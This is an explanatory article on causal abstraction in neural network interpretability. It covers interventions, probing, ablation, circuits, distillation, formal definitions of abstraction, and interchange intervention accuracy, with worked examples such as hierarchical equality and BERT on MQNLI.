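# Causal abstraction: explaining neural networks by simpler causal models, and training smaller models with it

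## Neural networks as causal models, and how small models learn from large ones

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description of a complicated system is faithful to that system. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, human brains and, most often in recent years, artificial neural networks. For a neural network, the simple description is usually an algorithm with a few steps. To test whether the algorithm is faithful to the network, researchers change something in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the effects match. Since 2022 researchers have also trained networks to pass this test, including small networks that learn from large ones.

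### Inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using another set of numbers, called weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative results with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights are fixed once training ends. All the activations at one layer together form the hidden state.

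Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a hidden state for each token. Each layer adds to these hidden states through attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and small networks called MLPs, which work on each position separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the hidden state after any layer as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the attention heads and MLPs have added so far. The model uses the last hidden state to compute its output logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

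### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. An intervention overrides a mechanism and lets the rest of the model run. The most common kind replaces the mechanism with a constant, so the variable keeps one value regardless of its usual causes. A "soft" intervention replaces the mechanism with a different function. For example, the rule "true when X is above 5" might become "true when X is 5 or less".

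A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some variable had taken another value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains how to evaluate such a claim by intervening on a causal model, which means setting the variable to that value, running the model and reading off the result.

A very small network shows all of this. It has an input X, one hidden neuron H and an output Y, with these mechanisms:

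H = max(0, X − 2)

Y = X + 3H

| Run | X | H | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 5 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 5, with H held at 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The last row shows an intervention that sets H to 0. X stays at 5 because H plays no part in X's mechanism, while Y drops from 14 to 5. The hidden neuron therefore accounts for 9 of the original output of 14 on input 5. Comparing the two ordinary runs could not have revealed this, since X and H both changed between them. No ordinary input produces the combination of values in the last row.

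Philosophers of science who define causes this way are called interventionists. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) sets out their view that one variable is a direct cause of another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. By this definition, H and X are both direct causes of Y. For example, raising X from 5 to 6 while holding H at 3 changes Y from 14 to 15.

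A large network is also a causal model, with more variables. Each activation is a variable, the weights fix its mechanism, and a forward pass (one run of the network on an input) solves the model with the input variables held at chosen values. Anyone who has the weights can stop the computation, read any activation, overwrite it and let the rest continue, which nobody can do with a hurricane or a brain. Geiger and colleagues emphasize this point because it means that claims about the inside of a network can be tested with unusually strict experiments.

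### What a complete description leaves out

It follows that every neural network already has an exact causal model, which is the network itself. A Stanford AI Lab blog post treats this as something of a paradox, because one can trace every operation of a deep learning model and still not know whether it handles a certain kind of input, treats groups of people fairly, or is safe to deploy. Millière and Buckner likewise object that writing out a language model as one giant mathematical function would describe it completely but be useless for explaining what it does in a particular case.

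The Stanford post describes a network that adds three numbers and never makes a mistake. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to their sum. But a different network might start with the last two. Both networks give the same output for every input, so we can't tell them apart by testing inputs against outputs. We can tell them apart by intervening on the intermediate sum. Given 1, 3 and 5, both networks normally output 9. If we set the intermediate sum to 9 in each, the network that starts with the first two numbers outputs 9 + 5 = 14, and the other outputs 1 + 9 = 10.

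Inspecting the weights doesn't help much either, even in a tiny network. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network with eight neurons per layer that learns to answer "true" when, given two pairs of shapes, both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. They report that the trained network's weights give no insight into whether it works this way.

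The neuroscientist David Marr introduced the standard vocabulary for this in 1982. He distinguished the function a system computes (and why), the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. A network's weights and activations belong to the machinery, while a record of its inputs and outputs gives the function. Behaviour alone amounts to a causal model with only two variables, an input that causes an output, and the two adding networks share that model.

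A description at the level of the algorithm adds variables between the input and the output. These variables lead to predictions, such as 14 rather than 10, that can show the description to be wrong. Without such a test, an algorithm that a researcher attributes to a network is what Geiger and colleagues call a "just-so" story.

### Why probes are not enough

The natural way to look for an algorithm's variables in a network is to check whether the activations contain them. Researchers do this with a probe, a small, often linear classifier that they train to predict some property from a hidden state, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe does well on new examples, the hidden state contains information about that property.

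Probing doesn't show whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Millière and Buckner compare it to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Good enough instruments could make this possible, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

Some of the problems with probes are technical. A probe can detect something that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech. It can also learn too much of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called the control task. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label, train a second probe to predict the labels, and compare its accuracy with the first probe's. Sometimes the difference is small. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026)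 cites a case in which accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the random one. A measure that also counts how long a description the labels need, given the probe, differed almost six-fold between the two tasks, so better measurement solves part of the problem.

It does not address the main problem. Suppose the small network above had a second hidden neuron, equal to X − 1, whose weight into the output was zero. A probe would find X − 1 there with perfect accuracy, even though intervening on that neuron would never change Y.

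This happens in real networks too. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned an image transformer to count between one and ten shapes on a grid, until it made no errors. They then trained linear probes on its tokens at every layer and, separately, copied the activations of chosen tokens from the run on one image into the run on another. In the final layers, probes on the tokens that covered a shape recovered the total count more than 90% of the time, but overwriting those tokens did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but overwriting a single shape's token could change an answer of 1 to 2. Probing therefore overstated the causal role of the shape tokens in the final layers and understated it in the middle layers. The evidence is limited to one network, artificial images and 20 image pairs, and with three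 or four shapes, overwriting the tokens often moved the answer only part of the way. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can read from it.

Interventions do better because overwriting a variable cuts it off from its own causes, so any change in the output must have come through that variable. Yanai Elazar and colleagues added an intervention to probing in 2021 and called the method amnesic probing. They find the direction w that a probe relies on, remove the component along w from each hidden state h, which leaves h − (h·w / w·w) w, and run the rest of the network. Probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the network's performance depended on the probed property.

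A null result here needs careful interpretation, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere, and the subtraction may leave traces behind or damage something unrelated. Still, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) seems right to recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and confirming them by other means, above all by intervening.

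### Ablation and circuits

The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, with its average over a dataset or with its value on some other input, or by adding a lot of random noise to it. Holding H at 0 in the small network was an ablation. It showed that H matters, but not that H computes how far the input exceeds 2. This is the usual limit of the method. Geiger and colleagues note that ablation studies test whether a network uses a concept but leave open how. In larger networks, a single neuron often helps represent several concepts, so removing it disrupts all of them at once.

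Researchers also use ablation to check circuits. A network is a graph of components that pass information to one another, and a circuit is a part of that graph that carries out a particular task. The best-known circuit completes repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B C A B, a transformer with two layers of attention heads predicts C. At each position, a head in the first layer stores information about the previous token, so the position of C contains information about B. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to that position and raises the probability of C.

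A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it harms the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Even a perfect circuit mainly identifies where a computation happens, so researchers still have to work out which quantity each part represents.

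### Distillation

Large networks take a lot of computing power to run, so people train small ones to imitate them. This is called distillation, with the large network as the teacher and the small one as the student. *KDFP* (2026) traces the idea to work by Cristian Buciluă and colleagues in 2006, in which the teacher produced synthetic training data for the student. In the version that became standard, from Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, the student is trained to match the teacher's whole output distribution.

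Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, illustrate why the whole distribution is worth having. The label on a photograph is just "cat". A teacher might give cat 0.72, fox 0.20, dog 0.06 and rabbit 0.02, and so pass on the further fact that this cat looks rather like a fox. To bring out the smaller numbers, distillation usually divides the logits by a "temperature" before the softmax. Going from a temperature of 1 to 2 would turn 0.72 and 0.20 into about 0.50 and 0.27. The student then minimises

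loss = CE(label, student) + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student)

CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the student gives the correct label a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all answers of p · log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. λ sets how much weight the loss gives to matching the teacher.

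This loss doesn't measure what happens inside either network. Suppose the teacher is the network that adds the first two numbers first, and the student is the one that adds the last two first. Their outputs agree on every input, so the student has nothing left to learn from the teacher's outputs, even though it computes the sum differently. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) makes the general point that the student has to infer for itself how to do the task.

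This is harmless for the two adders unless someone intervenes on them. It is riskier for ordinary students, which match their teachers only approximately and only on the data used. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) cites findings that standard distillation often leads students to rely on spurious correlations instead of the teacher's way of reasoning. Those correlations may well not hold on unfamiliar inputs.

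One remedy is to match the hidden states too. Fang and colleagues describe losses that add a penalty for the distance between the teacher's hidden state at some layer and the student's. This requires access to the teacher's activations, which the owners of proprietary models do not provide. It also has the same problem as probes, because a student's hidden state can contain everything that the teacher's does even if the student's later layers don't use it. Testing whether the two networks use the information in the same way requires changing it in both and comparing the effects.

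That comparison can be used to train a network as well as to diagnose it. In the talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) points out that gradient updates can push the network towards the responses that the chosen causal model predicts. This raises the questions of when a simple causal model is true of a network and whether training can make it true if it is not yet.

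## When a simple causal model is true of a detailed one

A simple causal model is true of a detailed one when intervening first and simplifying afterwards gives the same result as simplifying first and intervening afterwards. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a definition for causal models in general. One of its examples is a litre of gas. A detailed model of the gas would track about 10²² molecules, while a simple one has only a temperature and a pressure. To predict the effect of heating, we could speed up the molecules in the detailed model, run it and compute the pressure at the end, or we could raise the temperature in the simple model and read off the pressure. If both methods always give the same result, anyone who cares only about temperature and pressure can ignore the molecules.

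### Exact transformation

Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level one. Write L_i for L after an intervention i, and Run(L_i) for the values that all its variables then take. Comparing the models takes two translations. The state map τ (tau) turns a complete state of L into a complete state of H. The intervention map ω (omega) turns each allowed intervention on L into an intervention on H. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, then state the condition as one equation:

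τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i

If the equation holds, H is an exact transformation of L. On the left side, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention and run the simple model. Choosing an input counts as intervening on the input variables, so the equation also covers ordinary runs. Rubenstein and colleagues compared probability distributions instead of single states because their models contain random noise. This isn't necessary for a trained network that maps each input to one output.

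The intervention map must meet two conditions. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, since otherwise H would describe experiments nobody could carry out on the system. The map must also preserve order, which means if one low-level intervention merely adds to another, the same must be true of their high-level versions.

Rubenstein and colleagues show what goes wrong without the second condition. Suppose X1 is always 1, X2 is random, and the high-level model contains only their sum, S. Holding X2 at 0 makes S equal to 1. If we then hold X1 at 0 as well, S becomes 0. In the low-level model, we keep the first intervention and add a second. In the high-level model, we have to undo the first intervention, which fixed S at 1, to fix S at 0. Each prediction is correct on its own, but the two models differ in which interventions can follow which.

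Some simplifications fail because they combine causes that have opposite effects. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments disagreed about whether raising it did harm or good. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. According to current consensus, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL and a diet that adds 20 units of HDL therefore raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the risk. Any mechanism from total cholesterol to heart disease will be wrong about at least one of the diets.

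Sums and averages can still be good high-level variables if their parts are interchangeable, which LDL and HDL are not, because their effects differ. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for linear models in which one group of variables influences another. If every variable in the first group has the same total effect on the second, a model that contains only the two averages is an exact transformation of the original, as long as interventions always set a whole group at once.

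### Loopholes

Exact transformation turned out to be too easy to satisfy. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. Suppose each model has only one possible set of background conditions and the only intervention we allow is to do nothing, so each always ends up in one state. Let τ map every state of one model to the state where the other always ends up. The equation then holds in both directions, because it only has to match that one outcome.

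Another of their examples concerns causation more directly. In model A, X2 copies X1. In model B, the two variables are unrelated. Suppose we allow only interventions that set X1 in model A, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in model B. If ω pairs these interventions, all the predictions agree, even though X1 causes X2 only in model A. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) adds that a transformation can remain exact when τ shuffles values that have the same probability, even if the result makes no causal sense.

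Beckers and Halpern close each of these loopholes. They require the match to hold for every probability distribution over background conditions, so that nobody can pick a convenient one. They require τ to reach every high-level state. They also derive ω from τ instead of leaving it as a free choice. An intervention that fixes some low-level variables leaves a certain set of states possible. If τ maps that set onto exactly the set of high-level states in which one or more variables have particular values, the intervention corresponds to fixing those variables at those values. Otherwise, it has no high-level counterpart. In the example of models A and B, τ leaves every state as it is, so ω must leave every intervention as it is, and the trick no longer works.

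The strictest definition in their paper, constructive abstraction, is the one that matters most for neural networks.

### Constructive abstraction

In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none of them. Each group also has a map from its joint values to the values of its high-level variable. The groups and maps together are the alignment. They settle both translations:

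- τ applies each group's map to that group's current values.
- ω turns "hold this group at the values z" into "hold the high-level variable at the value that the map assigns to z".

H is a constructive abstraction of L if the equation for exact transformation holds with these two translations.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the idea with an election. There are 99 voters, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each vote. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and has a variable for the number of yes votes in each group, plus one for which side wins. Holding one person's vote at "yes" has no high-level counterpart, since the group's total still depends on the other 32 people. Holding all 33 votes in a group corresponds to holding the group's total at their sum. The abstraction works because the result depends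 on the votes only through the totals. If one person's vote counted double, two voting patterns with the same totals could produce different winners, which is the same problem as with total cholesterol.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment breaks down into three operations:

- *Dropping variables.* We ignore some low-level variables and connect their causes directly to their effects.
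- *Merging variables.* We treat a group of variables as a single variable, whose values are all the combinations of the old values.
- *Merging values.* We treat several values of a variable as one.

For the first group of voters, merging variables turns 33 votes into one variable with 2³³ possible values, about 8.6 billion. Merging values then reduces these to the 34 possible totals. We can always perform the three operations, but the result is an abstraction only if it satisfies the equation for exact transformation. The equation fails if we merged values that have different effects on the variables we kept.

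### A worked example: hierarchical equality

The standard example is hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of shapes where the answer is "same" if both pairs match or neither does. The psychologist David Premack introduced it in 1983 to study abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can learn it, while pigeons and some other primates have not learned it. Some researchers argued that learning it requires a symbolic architecture, which made it an interesting test for neural networks.

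We can write the obvious algorithm as a circuit of three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. With four binary inputs A1 to A4, the circuit is:

B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)

B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)

C = XNOR(B1, B2)

B1 records whether the first two inputs are equal, B2 does the same for the last two, and C is 1 ("same") if B1 and B2 agree.

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the circuit with a small network of thirteen variables, whose weights they chose by hand. It has four inputs X1 to X4, two hidden layers of four neurons each (P1 to P4 and Q1 to Q4 below) and an output Y. Written out, its mechanisms are:

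P1 = max(0, X1 − X2)

P2 = max(0, X2 − X1)

P3 = max(0, X3 − X4)

P4 = max(0, X4 − X3)

Q1 = max(0, P1 + P2 − P3 − P4)

Q2 = max(0, P3 + P4 − P1 − P2)

Q3 = max(0, P1 + P2)

Q4 = max(0, P3 + P4)

Y = max(0, Q1 + Q2 − 0.99·Q3 − 0.99·Q4)

At most one of P1 and P2 is above zero on any input, and their sum is the distance between X1 and X2. Likewise, P3 + P4 is the distance between X3 and X4. Q1 + Q2 is the difference between these two distances. The terms with 0.99 matter when objects have arbitrary numerical codes, because the distances within two unequal pairs can then differ, and the network should still treat the pairs as alike.

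The alignment is simple, although nothing in these equations looks like a logic gate. Each A lines up with the corresponding X. B1 lines up with the group {P1, P2} and is 1 if P1 = P2. B2 lines up with {P3, P4} in the same way. C lines up with Y and is 1 if Y is 0. The second hidden layer doesn't belong to any group.

On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match, so every hidden neuron and Y are 0, and the answer is "same". On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair doesn't match, so P1 is 1 and P2 is 0. To intervene, we run the network on (1, 1, 0, 0) again, but hold P1 and P2 at their values from (1, 0, 0, 0).

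| Run of the network | P1, P2 | P3, P4 | Q1, Q2, Q3, Q4 | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | same |
| Input (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |
| Input (1, 1, 0, 0), with P1, P2 held at 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |

The output Y goes from 0 to 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer flips, although the inputs are still two matching pairs. The corresponding intervention in the circuit holds B1 at 0. B2 is still 1, so the two values differ and C becomes 0. The models therefore give the same answer under the intervention, as they do in the two ordinary runs.

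One match proves little, but this network is small enough to check completely. With inputs of 0 and 1, P1 + P2 is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and P3 + P4 does the same for the second pair. Y depends on the first hidden layer only through these two sums. That leaves four cases:

| P1 + P2 | P3 + P4 | Y | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | same | same |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | different | different |
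| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | different | different |
| 1 | 1 | max(0, −1.98) = 0 | same | same |

The circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network because it makes no difference whether the inputs produced the sums or an intervention fixed them. The three operations turn the network into the circuit. We drop the second hidden layer, merge P1 with P2 and P3 with P4, and then merge the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "unequal". The last step discards which member of the pair was larger, which is harmless because Y never depends on it.

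*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the journal version of the paper by Geiger and colleagues, extends the example to three shapes and eight neurons per layer. There are 81 possible inputs and more than half a million ways to fix both hidden groups at values they have on other inputs. The accompanying code confirms that the network and the algorithm always agree.

The phrase "values they have on other inputs" needs care, because no input makes P1 and P2 both equal to 1, but we could still set them both to 1 by hand. Under the rule for B1, the first pair would then count as matching, because P1 = P2. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the circuit would output "same", but the network would compute Y = 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02, which means "different".

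Geiger and colleagues avoid this by leaving the maps undefined for values that no input produces, whereas Beckers and Halpern require a map to cover every value. The looser rule seems right for networks, since hardly any algorithm would still describe a network whose activations were set to arbitrary values. But the abstraction then doesn't describe what the network does in states that its inputs never produce.

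### Why matching outputs and correlated states are not enough

If we only allow interventions on the inputs, causal abstraction only requires the simple and detailed models to give the same output for the same input, as the two adding networks did. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit for hierarchical equality that passes this weaker test. Its variable D1 records whether the first two inputs are equal, as B1 does. But its variable D2 computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and the output copies D2.

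The two circuits give the same output on all 16 inputs, and D1 always has the same value as B1. Yet if we hold B1 at 0 on the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the original circuit's output changes from "same" to "different", while holding D1 at 0 changes nothing. D1 contains the right information, but the rest of the second circuit doesn't use it. The original circuit is therefore not a constructive abstraction of the second when B1 is lined up with D1. We could still define new variables from D1 and D2 under which the second circuit becomes the original, so whether the original counts as an abstraction of the second depends on which re-descriptions we permit.

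In their preprint, Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden neurons, max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x1) and x1 + x2, and its output is half their sum. For the inputs 4 and 1, the hidden neurons have the values 3, 0 and 5, and the output is 4. Geiger and colleagues drop the third neuron, merge the other two into one variable, and then merge that variable's values into yes and no, according to whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The resulting algorithm outputs the first number if the answer is yes and the second number otherwise.

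The preprint calls this algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network, but it does not meet the definition. Suppose the network runs on 1 and 2 while its first two neurons are held at 3 and 0, their values for inputs 4 and 1. The output is (3 + 0 + 3) / 2 = 3, which is neither 1 nor 2. The corresponding intervention in the algorithm sets the yes-or-no variable to "yes", and the output is 1. The mistake is in the last step, where merging the values kept only the information about which number is larger. The network's output depends instead on how far apart the numbers are. A high-level variable for that distance would have met the definition.

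Testing on ordinary inputs could not have revealed the error, because the algorithm gives the correct answer every time. A probe would also have found the yes-or-no variable, because it can be predicted perfectly from the two neurons.

### What later versions add

Constructive abstraction doesn't allow high-level variables to share low-level ones. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object whose kinetic energy is ½mv² and whose potential energy is 9.81mh. Both depend on the mass m, so we can't divide mass, velocity and height into a separate group for each kind of energy. Their weaker definitions cover this case, provided that we always set all three quantities at once. The need for separate groups would be a severe limitation for neural networks, because several concepts are often spread over the same neurons.

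Geiger and colleagues remove it by allowing a more general kind of intervention, called an interventional, which computes a variable's new mechanism from the old one instead of discarding the old one. For example, it can hold the tens digit of a number at 7 and leave the other digits alone. If the old mechanism gives 345, the new one gives 375. This lets us fix each digit separately, even though the digits all belong to one variable.

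Interventionals need limits because they can change a model in any way. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for sets of interventionals that share two properties with ordinary interventions. When we fix two different variables, the order doesn't matter, and when we fix the same variable twice, only the last value counts. Fixing digits has both properties. Flipping a binary variable lacks the second, because flipping it twice restores the original value. A set of interventionals with the right structure, which they call an intervention algebra, works exactly like ordinary interventions on some new set of variables. Researchers can then re-describe a layer's activations in new coordinates and look for groups among those coordinates. This seems necessary for trained networks. In one that had learned hierarchical equality, researchers found no groups of neurons that matched the circuit until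 they rotated the coordinates. The 2025 theory also has a graded version of the relation for networks that only approximately match an algorithm.

Other researchers have rebuilt the definition in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. Zennaro's review, *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022), traces this work to Rischel in 2020. It also describes a proposal by Otsuka and Saigo to treat an abstraction as a natural transformation, a family of translations for which translating and then carrying out a process always gives the same result as carrying out the corresponding process and then translating. This generalizes the equation for exact transformation. Englberger and Dhami, in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), and Lorenz and Tull, in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), independently developed the idea further.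 Lorenz and Tull think Otsuka and Saigo's version suits equivalent models better than real simplifications.

Lorenz and Tull's main contribution is to classify the earlier definitions by the direction in which they translate interventions. In the small network above, "hold B1 at 0" has two low-level counterparts, because P1 and P2 could be (1, 0) or (0, 1). A map between specific interventions therefore has to run upwards, from low level to high level, as exact transformations do. But if the value is left unspecified, "hold B1" has only one counterpart, "hold P1 and P2". A map between these unspecified interventions can run downwards, and Lorenz and Tull prove that constructive abstraction amounts to such a map. They regard the downward version as more fundamental, because it depends only on which parts of the two models correspond.

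Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction, which requires every high-level mechanism to have its own piece of the low-level model that does the same job. Constructive abstraction only compares how the two models respond as wholes. On the values that inputs produce, the small network has such pieces, since P1 and P2 do the job of the gate B1, and the neurons after the first hidden layer do the job of C. Englberger and Dhami's definition, once corrected, also describes this relation. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy it.

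A weaker relation, called interchange abstraction, covers only the internal values that some input produces. In practice, these may be the only values on which anyone can check a real network.

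## Testing the match by swapping internal states

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input, the source input, and copy an internal value. They then insert that value into a run on a different input, the base input, and see how the output changes.

### One swap, step by step

Geiger, Lu and colleagues, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is again that it starts with the first two numbers, and that it stores their sum S at a particular location. With the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6), the test has four steps:

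1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and store the activations at the location aligned with S.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite that location with the stored activations and let the rest of the computation continue.
3. Do the same in the algorithm. S is 4 + 5 = 9 on the source input, so hold S at 9 while the algorithm runs on the base input. The result is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Compare the two outputs.

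If the network also outputs 12, the swap succeeds. An output of 6 would mean the swap had no effect, and 15 would suggest that the location carries the whole sum instead of only its first part.

Researchers can run this test without knowing how the network encodes the number 9. Constructive abstraction requires a map from activations to high-level values, and the source input determines what the stored activations map to. They stand for 9 because the algorithm computes 9 on that input. Geiger and colleagues point out that this fails if the network has identical activations on two inputs for which the algorithm computes different sums. No consistent map then exists, so the hypothesis is false for that location.

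In practice, the test is usually even weaker than interchange abstraction, because researchers compare only the final outputs. Comparing outputs is enough when the algorithm has a single intermediate variable and every swap succeeds. With several variables, researchers also need to swap more than one at a time, each from its own source. Suppose a network keeps five copies of a yes-or-no answer and outputs the majority, but the hypothesis is that the network outputs "yes" only if at least four copies are "yes". Swapping one copy never reveals the mistake, but if the base answer is "yes" and we swap in two copies of "no", the network still outputs "yes" while the hypothesis predicts "no".

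Comparing outputs also can't detect a made-up variable that has no effect on the output. If the variable is aligned with neurons that also have no effect on the output, the hypothesis passes the test no matter what the variable is supposed to compute.

### From one swap to a score

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write it as an average over a set D of pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s:

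IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[L(b, s) = H(b, s)]

Here L(b, s) is the network's output on b after the swap from s, and H(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. The term 1[…] is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If b and s are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the fraction of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses IIA to score how well a method locates a causal variable.

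IIA is one way to measure approximate abstraction, the graded version of the relation. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction by three choices: how to measure the similarity of two outcomes, how often to sample each intervention, and how to combine the results into one number. In their example, a detailed model adds two whole numbers, while a simple one adds only multiples of 10. If we round both numbers down to multiples of 10 before adding, 17 + 25 becomes 10 + 20 = 30, although the true sum rounds down to 40. This error of 10 occurs whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do in 45 of the 100 combinations.

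The simple model is therefore exactly right 55% of the time and off by 4.5 on average. Its largest error, the measure that Sander Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2019, is 10. The average error is a good summary, but the largest error is more useful when even one bad failure is unacceptable.

### Why a score needs a baseline

A network can get an IIA of 50% without using the variable at all. For example, in the XNOR circuit for hierarchical equality with binary inputs, the variable B1 represents whether the first pair matches. For random base and source inputs, B1 differs between the two runs half of the time, and swapping it then changes the circuit's output. A network that solves the task but whose output the swap doesn't change therefore gives the predicted output in the other half of the cases, and scores 50%.

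Swapping too much of the network's state also gives a score of one half. If the swapped location contains the whole hidden state, the network outputs the source input's answer. This matches the circuit's output whenever the second pair has the same status in both inputs, which happens half of the time.

The baseline also depends on the inputs. With ten equally likely shapes instead of two, a random pair matches only 10% of the time. B1 then differs between base and source with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so a network unaffected by the swap scores 82%. Sampling more inputs with matching pairs would lower this baseline.

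One remedy is to score only the swaps that should change the output, on which such a network gets 0%. But in a task with two answers, a network would then score 100% if the swaps simply damaged it in a way that always flipped its output. Researchers therefore also need swaps that should leave the output unchanged, and it helps to report the two scores separately.

A high score is also weak evidence when the hypothesis makes few claims about how the model computes its answer. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. At each layer they looked for each of the three numbers, each sum of two, and the total. The hypothesis that a layer carries the total was perfectly accurate at every layer, including early ones where the model had not added anything yet. If everything in a layer that affects the output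 is replaced with its values from the source input, the model always gives the source input's answer, as this hypothesis predicts.

Tests of the other hypotheses showed that the three separate numbers were present up to layer 4 and that only the total was left by layer 11. Between those layers, every hypothesis except the trivial one had an intermediate score. Pîslar and colleagues suspected that the model was at different stages of the computation for different inputs, so they let different algorithms explain different inputs and assumed no internal structure for the remaining inputs. Explaining more of the inputs generally meant accepting a lower IIA.

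### An early test on language

Geiger and colleagues applied the method in 2021 to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used MQNLI, a dataset of artificial sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". An algorithm computes the correct label for each pair of sentences by comparing them piece by piece, working up a tree from the relations between individual words to the relation between the whole sentences. They tested thirteen simplified versions of this algorithm, each with one intermediate variable, the relation at one node of the tree.

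In a simplified example, the base input pairs "some happy baker" with "no baker", which contradict each other. Here "happy baker" entails "baker". In the source input, the corresponding phrases are "happy person" and "happy baker", so the entailment runs the other way. Swapping this reversed relation into the base computation should change the answer to neutral, the correct label for "some happy person" and "no baker".

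The main network was BERT, a transformer pretrained on ordinary text, which reached 88.5% accuracy on the hardest test set. The baseline was a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. It reached only 46.3% on the same test set, despite 99.4% on its training data. For each node, the researchers tried dozens of locations in BERT, mainly the hidden states above the relevant words at each of its 12 layers. At each location, they performed a swap for every ordered pair of 1,000 examples that BERT had classified correctly, a million swaps in all.

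Instead of IIA, they looked for the largest set of examples on which the hypothesis held without exception. They connected two examples if the swap succeeded in both directions, and then searched for the largest group in which every example was connected to every other. At least one swap in the group had to change the predicted output. The results for some of the nodes were:

| Relation between the two sentences' … | BERT | LSTM |
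|---|---|---|
| object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| negations | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| subject adjectives | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The best location for the object noun phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence. Probes, by contrast, detected the relation at nearly every location. This supports the conclusion that BERT had learned part of the algorithm and the LSTM hardly any of it.

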